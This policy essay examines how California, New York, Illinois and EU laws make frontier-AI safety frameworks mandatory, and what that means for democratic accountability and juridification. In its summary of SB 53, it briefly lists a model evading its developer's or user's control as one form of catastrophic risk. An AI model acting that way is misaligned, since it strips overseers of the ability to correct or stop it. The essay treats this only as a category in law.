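# Turning Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks into Law: What It Does to Democratic Accountability

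## Company safety frameworks and the laws that now cover them

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the first ones in 2023 and 2024 for their most capable systems, which the industry calls frontier models. No law required this, and a company that dropped part of its framework risked little beyond bad press. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them for breaking it. The European Union's AI Act places comparable duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models.

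### What a framework contains

A typical framework has four main parts. A *capability threshold* describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. A *test* estimates whether a given model has that ability. A *safeguard* is a measure the company promises to have in place once a model crosses the threshold, such as filters on dangerous requests or tighter security against theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The *rule for halting* sets out when the company will stop training or hold back a release because its safeguards are not good enough.

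The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has all four. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons when it can give novices (people with only a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. OpenAI tests for this with automated evaluations and slower work by human experts. An internal committee reviews the results and the planned safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI may release a model at this level only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the next level, "Critical", the halting rule requires OpenAI to stop further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate at that level.

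Tests measure whether a model has crossed a threshold less directly than this outline suggests. Testers infer whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen from indirect evidence, such as its answers to questions about laboratory work that people without hands-on experience tend to get wrong. Someone then has to judge whether a given score means that the model has crossed the threshold, and under a voluntary framework that person works for the developer.

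California's legislature has since written its own definition. Under SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a "frontier AI framework" means documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain conduct by the model counts:

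- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Much of what people ordinarily complain about in AI, such as biased hiring tools or lost jobs, therefore falls outside these frameworks altogether.

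The statute lists ten topics that a framework must address. They include thresholds, safeguards (which the statute calls mitigations), and several topics beyond the four parts above: outside assessors, security for unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, and risks from the developer's own use of its models before release. The list does not include a rule for halting. The developer must describe how it reviews the adequacy of its mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model, but its own framework determines whether inadequate mitigations stop the deployment. This omission matters because the halting rule is the part of a framework most likely to cost a company money.

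The statute requires a "large frontier developer" ("large developer" for short) to write a framework. A company is a large developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

### From pledges to statutes

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their systems before release, and to protect unreleased model weights. They said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

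Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, the first company framework with thresholds tied to safeguards, and OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would treat as intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Most of the leading developers had therefore already pledged to follow the halting rule that is missing from California's list.

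California's legislature first passed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, as the law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. Newsom then asked a group of academics and other experts for recommendations. SB 53 builds on their report, according to the governor's official announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It is the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. When Newsom signed it, he described it as a blueprint for other states.

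In the statute's opening findings, California's legislature wrote that the major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks an industry best practice. But not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so the legislature concluded that reporting had to become mandatory. New York's legislature repeated this finding almost word for word in *S. 8828*. California's legislature was concerned about uneven disclosure, and nowhere in its findings did it object that companies had set their thresholds too high or their safeguards too low. A law based on that diagnosis will naturally leave the content of a framework to the company.

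New York followed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that, after pressure from the technology industry, the text she approved demanded less of developers than the one the legislature had passed that summer. An amending act replaced the original article with one much closer to California's. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

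An early version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to any state law of this kind, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

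California returned to outside checks two months later, when Newsom signed two bills on the same day, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate private organisations with expertise in assessing AI risk (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

### Some legal terms

A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature, such as SB 53. In American usage, a *regulation* is a binding rule that a government agency issues under authority granted by a statute. In the European Union, a regulation is itself legislation that applies directly in every member state, such as the AI Act. A *technical standard* is a standards body's document of agreed specifications or methods, and its use is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. *Soft law* consists of norms that guide conduct but are not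 themselves legally enforceable, such as the White House and Seoul commitments.

A legislature *delegates* when it gives someone else the power to fill in, apply or check a rule. New York and California have done this differently. New York's RAISE Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and authorises it to adopt regulations, including new reporting requirements if the office thinks they would help safety and transparency. In California, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Instead, the state's Department of Technology sends the legislature a yearly recommendation, and only the legislature can change the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. New York's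 law can therefore adapt faster, while California leaves the decision about which developers to cover with legislators, whom voters can remove.

### The laws and their dates

The table gives the position in early October 2026.

| Law | Adopted | Takes effect | Source of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | Duties from 2 August 2025; European Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Article 113 of the Act |
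| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Governor of California; Goodwin |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Andrews; AI Law Wiki; New York State Senate |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Skadden; Illinois General Assembly |
| California SB 813 | 9 September 2026 | 1 January 2027; agency must act by 1 January 2028 | CalMatters; Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* |
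| California AB 1405 | 9 September 2026 | Register due by 1 January 2029 | CalMatters |

Only SB 53 and the EU duties bind developers today. SB 813 will not directly bind them even after it takes effect. Its author's office calls the scheme voluntary, and the statute's requirements apply to the state agency and the organisations it designates. Auditors will begin checking large developers under Illinois law a year before California's deadline for setting up its register of auditors.

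In their wording, the three framework laws are closer to a national standard than to the "emerging patchwork" of state rules that the law firm Skadden describes. All three use the same definition of catastrophic risk, the same computing and revenue figures, and nearly the same ten topics. They differ on narrower matters, such as how soon a developer must report an incident (15 days in California, 72 hours in the other two states) and whether it must pay for an audit, which only Illinois requires. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the laws in effect a national standard because they largely match and because developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states anyway. With no comparable federal statute, three state legislatures are in practice setting terms for an industry whose products reach the whole country.

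The governors who signed these laws presented them as a gain in accountability. Newsom's announcement of SB 53 lists whistleblower protections and a civil penalty that the attorney general can enforce under the heading of accountability. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" escape accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people, the Daily Herald reported. A penalty gives the frameworks more force than they had when they were voluntary. But each company still chooses its own thresholds and writes the commitments that the attorney general would enforce, so it can limit what it is accountable for by promising little.

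A second worry is that the legislatures left gaps for other bodies to fill, and some of those bodies barely answer to elected officials. The first of the ten topics on each state's list is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Agencies, standards committees and the companies themselves write these standards and practices. Private auditors will judge compliance in Illinois, and an appointed office can add to the reporting rules in New York.

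Turning voluntary frameworks into law therefore raises the questions of whether it makes developers more answerable to the public than the voluntary frameworks did, and whether it transfers the power to set safety standards to unelected bodies.

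## What juridification means

Both questions belong to an older debate about *juridification*, the spread of law, legal procedure and legal ways of thinking into an area that other norms used to govern. The word translates the German *Verrechtlichung*. As Tosel explains in *State, Law and Institutions* (2022), the political theorist Otto Kirchheimer first used it to describe how class conflict in Weimar Germany gradually lost its force as a political struggle when legal institutions and contracts took over the relations between workers and employers.

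The word has had a critical tone ever since. Norway's White Paper on Power and Democracy (2003) raised the concern that juridification erodes democracy, according to *Juridification and Social Citizenship*, a project page from the Norwegian research institute CMI. But people use the term for several things, and Magnussen and Banasiak warn in *Juridification* (2013) that the concept is unclear and the evidence about its social effects is weak.

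### Five dimensions

In *What is juridification?* (2005), the political scientist Lars Chr. Blichner and the sociologist Anders Molander distinguish five processes that are all called juridification. The table defines each one and gives an example from AI safety.

| Dimension | What happens | AI safety example |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive juridification | A political order adopts or changes its founding rules in a way that gives the legal system new powers | A treaty gives an international court jurisdiction over frontier developers (hypothetical) |
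| Expansion and differentiation of law | Law covers more activities, and its rules become more detailed and specialised | SB 53 makes publishing a safety framework a duty and lists ten topics for it |
| Conflict-solving by reference to law | People settle more disputes in court, or by arguing about what the law requires | California's attorney general seeks a penalty from a developer that skipped a safeguard its framework promised |
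| Growth of judicial power | Judges and lawyers gain influence over decisions that others used to make | A judge decides whether a risk was "foreseeable and material" |
| Legal framing | People come to think of themselves and others as holders of legal rights and duties | A researcher worried about a release first asks whether the law protects her as a whistleblower |

Only the expansion of law has clearly happened. The examples for conflict-solving and judicial power describe what SB 53 makes possible. The example for constitutive juridification is hypothetical because no AI law so far is a clear case of it. New York's new office comes closest, but it is an ordinary agency under an ordinary statute.

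One dimension of juridification can lead to another. *Juridification in Europe* (European Liberal Forum, 2018), summarizing Blichner and Molander, points out that judges gain power relative to legislators when a statute is vague, because they have to settle what it means. In SB 53, California's legislature left most of the detail to developers, so a judge in a case under the law may spend more time interpreting a company's document than the statute.

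Aidid (2024), in *Juridification and Regulating the Modern Lawyer*, defines juridification more widely, including the spread of law-like procedures inside organisations that have nothing to do with the courts. On that definition, the juridification of AI safety began in 2023, before any of the state laws, because OpenAI's framework already had written thresholds and a review committee. The definition is probably too broad to be much use, since most large companies have committees and written rules. But it suggests why legislators found frameworks easy to turn into law: the companies had already written them as rules.

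### Regulation, codification, judicialisation and standardisation

*Regulation* is the attempt to control conduct, with or without law. Scott's *Regulation in the Age of Governance* divides any system of control into a standard, a way of monitoring whether people meet it, and a way of correcting them when they do not. In the classic version, these are a legal rule, an inspecting agency and a sanction. But social norms, competition and design can also control people. For example, a developer that builds a filter into its model to block questions about pathogens is regulating its users without using the law.

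Judged by Scott's three parts, SB 53 changed little. The developer still sets the standard, monitors itself and corrects most failures, but the attorney general can now seek a penalty. American legislatures often give all three jobs to a single agency, so this arrangement is unusually light for the United States.

*Codification* means writing existing norms into a legal text. A legislature that collects rules judges have already made codifies them without bringing any new area under law. California's legislature both codified and juridified the industry's practice of publishing frameworks when it wrote that practice into a statute, because the practice had not been law before.

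*The Juridification of Politics* (Sieder, 2020) defines *judicialisation* as the displacement of political battles to the courts and treats it as one part of juridification. The framework laws have produced a good deal of juridification but provide for little judicialisation. They rely mainly on company documents, reports to officials and, in Illinois, private auditors.

*Standardisation* is the easiest of the four to confuse with juridification, partly because law also makes unlike things comparable. Sieder cites the anthropologists Jean and John Comaroff, who describe the worldwide turn to law as a form of standardisation. But technical standardisation can happen without law. A committee could agree on one test of whether a model helps novices make a pathogen, and every developer could adopt it because buyers or insurers asked for it.

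Juridification begins when a legislature, agency or court attaches legal consequences to a standard. SB 53 does this lightly, by requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate standards into their frameworks. European law can go further, by presuming that a company that follows certain standards has complied with the law. The text of the standard may be the same in every case, but the committee members who wrote it have far more power over other people once it has legal effect.

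### Habermas: law as a medium and as an institution

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made juridification a central term of social theory in the second volume of *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). He divided modern society into the *lifeworld* and the *system*. In the lifeworld, people coordinate by talking and relying on shared understandings, as in a family or a neighbourhood. In the system, which consists of the economy and the state administration, people coordinate through money and official power and do not need to agree.

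Habermas, who did not object to law as such, described four waves of juridification, which Hallonsten (2025) summarises in *The Long March Through the Institutions and the Fifth Wave of Juridification*. Absolute monarchies first gave states the means to rule by law. Constitutions then limited what the state could do to individuals, democratic constitutions gave citizens a part in making law, and the welfare state gave them the material security to use their rights. Hallonsten stresses that popular struggles produced the last three waves and that each moved some power from the state to the people.

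Habermas's complaint was about the welfare state. Suppose a woman falls ill and can no longer look after her children. Her problem is tied to her particular family and its history. To get help, she must describe it in categories that a statute sets for everyone, a caseworker must decide whether she fits them, and the help usually comes as money. She gains a right, but she also becomes the client of a bureaucracy, and the relatives or neighbours who used to work such things out together matter less. Habermas called this the colonisation of the lifeworld. He thought it also happened when law reached deep into schools and families.

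To explain when law does this harm, he distinguished between law as an *institution* and law as a *medium*. Law as an institution turns norms that people already hold, such as the norm against assault, into binding rules. Anyone can ask whether such a law is just, and its defenders need moral reasons to answer. Law as a medium creates relations that would not exist without it, such as a limited company or a class of benefit claimant. Officials can justify this kind of law by showing that they followed the correct procedure. It does harm when it takes over areas of life that depend on mutual understanding.

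Frontier AI law contains both kinds. A rule against releasing a model that its developer believes could help kill thousands of people would restate a moral view most people already hold. Legislators adopted the threshold of 10^26 computing operations to specify which companies they meant, and it does not reflect any earlier moral conviction. The distinction is hard to apply to a whole statute, and Tosel notes that Habermas gave it up in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992).

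In that later book, he no longer thought that the legal form itself caused the harm. He focused instead on whether the people affected by a law had helped work out what it should say. He also saw a more hopeful role for law, as a way for citizens to make what they have agreed in public debate binding on companies and agencies, which respond poorly to moral argument but do respond to legal duties. On this view, the amount of law covering frontier AI matters less than who took part in writing it.

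### Teubner's regulatory trilemma

Gunther Teubner, a German legal scholar, was also sceptical of ever more regulation, but for a different reason. He built on the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw modern society as a set of separate systems, including law, politics and the economy. Each has its own criteria, so courts consider whether conduct is lawful while businesses consider what it costs and earns. In *Autopoiesis in Law and Society* (1984), Teubner argued that law therefore cannot steer the economy directly. Lawmakers work with a simplified legal model of the industry they regulate, and their rules can at most prompt companies to adjust themselves.

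Scott gives the example of a legislature that attaches criminal penalties to a regulatory rule because it wants an industry to change its behaviour. A court then applies the ordinary principles of criminal law, which require proof of intent and proof beyond reasonable doubt. These principles protect defendants, but they often frustrate the legislature's aim, even though everyone in the courtroom has done their job properly.

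Teubner derived from this a *regulatory trilemma*, three ways regulation can fail. *Trilema regulatório*, a page on the criminology wiki Krimpedia, reproduces his wording. The AI cases below illustrate what each failure would look like and are not findings about any particular company.

- **Indifference.** The law changes nobody's behaviour. A developer publishes the framework that the statute requires, and its managers go on deciding about releases as they did before.
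- **Over-legalisation of the field.** Legal demands disrupt the work they were meant to improve. Safety researchers stop writing down worrying test results because a prosecutor might read them.
- **Over-socialisation of law.** The law loses its own standards and takes over those of the industry or of politicians. A court treats a safeguard as adequate because the other developers use the same one.

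Over-legalisation can develop gradually. In Scott's account of a utility industry, a regulator and a few established firms settle most matters by negotiation, with law in the background. Then new firms enter the market and the consensus breaks down. Lawyers start drafting the documents and attending the negotiations, and when disputes reach court, judges fall back on general contract or administrative law. At each step, the purpose of the original policy gets less attention. Frontier AI governance began similarly, with commitments that a handful of companies worked out with governments.

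Teubner's answer, set out in *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* (1983), was *reflexive law*, in which lawmakers stop trying to determine outcomes and instead set up and correct the procedures by which a field governs itself. Labour law often works this way, setting rules for how unions and employers bargain but leaving the wage to them. SB 53 similarly requires a framework but leaves the content to the developer.

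The resemblance is incomplete, however, because Teubner wrote of *democratic* self-regulatory mechanisms. A union gives workers a say, but none of the ten topics on California's list gives employees, users or the public a part in writing the framework.

In *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, the sociologist Erhard Blankenburg argued that Teubner had presented his own preferences about law as a stage in its evolution, and that laws setting procedures were nothing new. Teubner replied that he had not predicted inevitable progress, and that reflexive law was more specific than procedural law because its rules are designed around how a particular field already organises itself. This answers the charge of vagueness but makes reflexive law harder to practise. To design such rules for frontier AI, legislators need to know how developers work, and most of the people who know are employed by developers,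 so a sincere attempt at reflexive law could easily end in over-socialisation.

### Does the critique fit a few very large companies?

Habermas was worried about families, schools and people on benefits. His concern seems to apply less well to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A corporation exists only because company law creates it, so it has no life before law for legislators to colonise. It can also hire lawyers and lobbyists, while a benefits claimant usually has to accept the caseworker's form as it is. Keeping law out would not leave everyone equally free either. Teubner himself acknowledged that informal alternatives to law can strengthen whoever is already stronger, an objection he credited to the legal scholar Richard Abel.

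Research described by Tosel suggests that weak groups can also gain from juridification. The anthropologist Julia Eckert found that people in urban India who had suffered unlawful arrests and other abuses learned to use legal rules against the officials who had broken them. Some became experts and helped their neighbours do the same. Eckert called this "legalism from below", and it depends on ordinary people being able to use the law themselves. SB 53 gives employees some of this power through its whistleblower protections, but it leaves penalties for developers who break their frameworks to the attorney general, so a resident who fears what a model might do has to persuade that official to act.

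Teubner, however, did not confine the problem to private life. *Juridification of Social Spheres* (1987), a volume he edited, has whole sections on corporate and antitrust law. Hallonsten argues that a fifth wave of juridification has brought an explosion of audit and evaluation, along with a tendency to put appearances ahead of quality. Audits of AI developers could have the same effect, leading companies to care more about looking compliant than about doing the work well.

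Law might damage the working culture of an AI company's safety researchers more than the company itself. Their work depends on candour about uncertain results and on judgement that is hard to put into a rule. Child protection also relies on professional discretion, and Falch-Eriksen argues in *Juridification as a Threat to Human Rights Practice* that closer legal regulation there can erode what it should protect. If safety researchers began to write every evaluation report with a lawsuit in mind, the public would learn less from the reports, even if it received more of them.

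So Habermas's original critique, which concerned law that was too strong for the people it reached, mostly doesn't apply here, except perhaps to the researchers. Teubner's applies better. Of his three failures, over-socialisation looks the most serious for frontier AI, because the companies may turn out to be too powerful for the law to control. The rules cover very few developers, who hold most of the relevant knowledge, and the statutes already direct them to consider "industry-consensus best practices".

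### Three hard cases

Anthropic published its first framework by choice in 2023, and SB 53 now makes publication a duty. Even if the text were unchanged, law would have expanded, because the company can no longer withdraw its framework without consequences. Legal framing is also likely, since the company's lawyers now have a reason to read every sentence as a possible ground for a penalty. Judicial power and conflict-solving by law can follow, but only once somebody brings a case. Constitutive juridification is absent. The legislature has juridified the duty to make promises and keep them, but not the choice of thresholds.

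Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but it changes how a company proves compliance with the AI Act. The Act's duties apply to non-signatories too, and they must find another way to show that they have met them. The Act had already expanded the law, and the code differentiates it by spelling out general duties in detail. The code also leads to conflict-solving by law, because a signatory and the European Commission will argue over compliance by reference to its wording. Deciding whether to sign involves legal framing, because the company is also deciding how to defend itself later. Judges gain power only if a dispute reaches them, and until then the Commission's officials gain more. The code adds no constitutive juridification.

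The accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is barely juridification on Blichner and Molander's dimensions. It creates no legal duty, so law has not expanded, and it changes no founding rules. Someone who thinks a signatory has broken its word can complain to the press or to politicians, but this doesn't increase judicial power or the use of law to solve conflicts. At most there is some legal framing, if the companies' staff start to treat the pledge as though it bound them. Aidid's wider definition would also count any law-like procedures that the companies set up to honour it. The accord could become more juridified without any change to its wording if a regulator persuaded a court that breaking it had deceived customers under ordinary consumer protection law.

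## What democratic accountability requires, and how voluntary frameworks measure up

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge may face angry journalists and politicians. Whether that makes it accountable depends on what the word means. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a *forum*, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

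Suppose a developer releases a model before finishing its safety tests. If the developer is accountable to a legislative committee, it must tell the committee what it did and why. The committee can ask why the release could not wait. It then decides whether the explanation is good enough, and the developer may face consequences if it is not.

Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens included them because an actor who risks nothing is only volunteering information. But he required only that consequences be possible, and he defined them broadly. An ombudsman usually cannot punish anyone, but can expose a failure that parliament then presses a minister to fix. Bad publicity can count too. In Bovens's example, coverage of nepotism accusations ruined the career and public image of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner. So the lack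 of a court to enforce a voluntary framework doesn't by itself rule out accountability.

### The chain from voters to agencies

In Bovens's account, democratic accountability depends on a chain of delegation that starts with voters. A company's board is accountable too, but to its shareholders. Voters give power to representatives, who pass laws and leave ministers to carry them out. Ministers hand much of that work to civil servants and agencies. The agency must then explain its actions to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to voters at the next election. If an agency can hide from the legislature how it used its powers, voters have no sound basis for rewarding or punishing anyone for the result.

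Bovens was writing about public bodies, and AI developers do not fit neatly into his chain. Voters never delegated anything to OpenAI, so no representative has to answer for the thresholds it sets. Legislators can connect a company to the chain by giving an official in it, such as an attorney general or regulator, the power to question the company and impose consequences.

Most private companies owe the public no explanation for their product decisions. The case for treating frontier developers differently is that their mistakes could kill people who never used a model or agreed to bear the risk.

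Answering to a public body is also not quite the same as answering to voters. Bovens notes that judges who strike down laws may be good at preventing abuses of power while limiting what an elected majority can do. A court could likewise hold a developer to account in a way that elected representatives had little chance to influence.

### Transparency, liability, participation and good results

Transparency and liability are often mistaken for accountability. *Transparency* gives a forum information, but a developer that posts its test results online is transparent even if no official is allowed to ask what they mean. *Liability*, a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty, imposes consequences but does not always produce an explanation, since a company can often settle a lawsuit without telling the public what went wrong.

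*Participation* comes before accountability, which Bovens treats as answering for what one has already done. If a developer consults the public before setting a threshold, the consultation gives people some say in the threshold but no right to an explanation if the developer later ignores it.

Good results are also different from accountability. A developer could avoid every disaster without answering to anyone, as a wise monarch might. Political scientists usually discuss this possibility as a question of legitimacy.

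Fritz Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, asked why people obey policies that go against their interests, even when they could easily get away with disobeying. He answered that they believe the government has a right to decide. That belief can rest on *input legitimacy*, which comes from institutions that respond to what the governed want, or on *output legitimacy*, which comes from policies that solve their common problems. Elections mainly supply input legitimacy, while an independent central bank that keeps inflation low supplies output legitimacy.

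Scharpf argued that a democracy cannot fully make up for a failure on one side by doing well on the other. He also thought that policies need a stronger justification when they interfere with life, liberty or property. He had governments in mind, but the same reasoning applies to AI developers. Releasing a model that might help someone build a biological weapon needs far more justification than redesigning a chat window.

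Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010) added *throughput legitimacy*, the quality of what happens between input and output. Her *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?* (2019) lists its criteria as efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. Two agencies could adopt the same threshold under the same statute, one through public hearings and published reasons, the other through private calls with three developers. The legal basis and the protection would be identical, but the first agency would have much more throughput legitimacy.

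### Five questions

Bovens's definition covers what happens after an actor has done something. It does not address where the rules for judging that conduct came from, which matters when companies write their own. Input legitimacy is therefore a reason to ask who wrote the rules.

Scharpf also gives a reason to ask who can change a safety framework. Unelected power is easier to accept when elected politicians can take it back. In most democracies, independent agencies owe their independence to ordinary legislation, so a lasting political majority can reverse their decisions or remove their independence. By contrast, politicians can overturn the European Court of Justice's interpretation of the EU treaties only if every member state agrees to amend the treaties.

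Adding these two questions to the three parts of Bovens's definition gives a test for any arrangement:

1. Who writes the rule?
2. Who can demand an explanation?
3. Who judges whether the conduct met the rule?
4. Who can punish?
5. Who can change the rule?

The people who hold these powers do not all have to be elected officials. Few voters would want legislators to grade a model's answers about laboratory work with pathogens. An arrangement is democratic to the extent that elected representatives can find out how others use these powers and step in if they dislike what they find.

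### The baseline: a purely voluntary framework

The table applies the test to a framework that no law requires, leaving aside general laws such as those against deceiving customers.

| Question | Answer under a purely voluntary framework |
|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | The developer |
| Who can demand an explanation? | The developer's board and, to some extent, its investors; anyone else can ask, but the developer need not reply |
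| Who judges? | The developer's staff and leadership; outsiders can judge what the company publishes |
| Who can punish? | No public body; customers and employees can leave, and the press can damage the company's reputation |
| Who can change the rule? | The developer, whenever it likes; legislators can override it only by passing a law |

The 2023 White House commitments were slightly better than this on the first question, because officials serving an elected president negotiated them. But the White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept them, as Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). A year after the first seven companies signed, the magazine MIT Technology Review asked them how they had carried out their promises. The commitments did not oblige them to answer, and Inflection didn't, though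 the other six did.

Tony Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reaches a harsher verdict. The paper rates six ways of governing technology, including the EU AI Act, American regulation of medical devices that use AI, and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. It uses six dimensions:

- legitimacy, whether those in charge justify their decisions with reasons that the people affected could accept;
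- accountability, in Bovens's sense;
- corrigibility, whether outsiders can correct or halt an AI system;
- non-domination, whether the people affected can effectively contest decisions;
- subsidiarity, whether the right level of government decides;
- institutional resilience, whether the arrangement survives the failure of one part.

Each rating is strong, adequate, strained or failing. Rost rates voluntary commitments as failing on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience, and as strained on the other two criteria. No other arrangement in the paper does as badly. On accountability, Rost rates the AI Act as strained and the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices as strong.

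For each dimension, Rost asked the same question about every case and rated it by comparing the evidence with written descriptions of the four levels. The descriptions are in an appendix, so others can check the reasoning. But Rost devised the framework, chose the cases and made every rating without a second rater. Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses for others to test.

Some of the results also follow from the descriptions themselves. An arrangement fails on legitimacy if private actors exercise something like governmental authority with no democratic authorisation and no accountability to those affected. Self-regulation could hardly have been rated any other way, so its rating adds little to the definition.

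The accountability rating is more informative. Rost argues that voluntary commitments meet none of Bovens's conditions. In Rost's example, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025 in ways that outside observers saw as weakening it, and no external body could make the company justify the change or face consequences for it. Rost is right about formal powers, but "none" is too strong. Bovens allowed for informal obligations and damage to reputation, and the outside observers were passing judgement. Still, an arrangement fails on Rost's scale if it lacks even one condition, and voluntary frameworks lack a body that can require an explanation.

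### Did the companies keep their promises?

Companies can keep voluntary commitments even when no one enforces them. Wang and colleagues studied how far all 16 signatories of the White House AI commitments had done so. The signatories were the original seven companies, eight more that signed in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to find material they had missed. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

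The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The original seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

Scores varied just as much between promises. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell them. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but its own counts work out at 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology's capabilities, limitations and impact.

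A zero means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so the scores do not show that the companies broke about half of their promises. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason to say little about how. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof.

Some of the points were also easy to earn. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically got credit for watermarking, and all 16 companies got a point for belonging to a consortium run by a US government institute. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

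The figure does show that outsiders who searched hard could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. This is almost as bad for accountability as a broken promise, because people can't hold a company to a commitment if they can't tell whether the company kept it. The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The original signatories may have scored well because they had promised what they were already doing, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited those companies' existing practices better.

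The Seoul commitments of 2024 required companies to write a safety framework, which the White House commitments had not done. It is much easier to check whether a company has published a document than whether it has secured its weights. The list of signatories later grew from sixteen companies to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a count in which eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework, even though the deadline had passed in February 2025. That count is consistent with a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which found that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks.

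Publishing a framework does not necessarily commit a company to much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks against risk-management criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median score. The researchers, who work for SaferAI, accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

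Their complaint about wording is more serious. They found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do, or to check afterwards whether it had kept its word. A regulator or a court would have the same trouble. Legislators can give either one the power to judge and punish companies, but it can use that power only if the commitments are specific enough to tell when a company has broken them.

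### The case for voluntary frameworks

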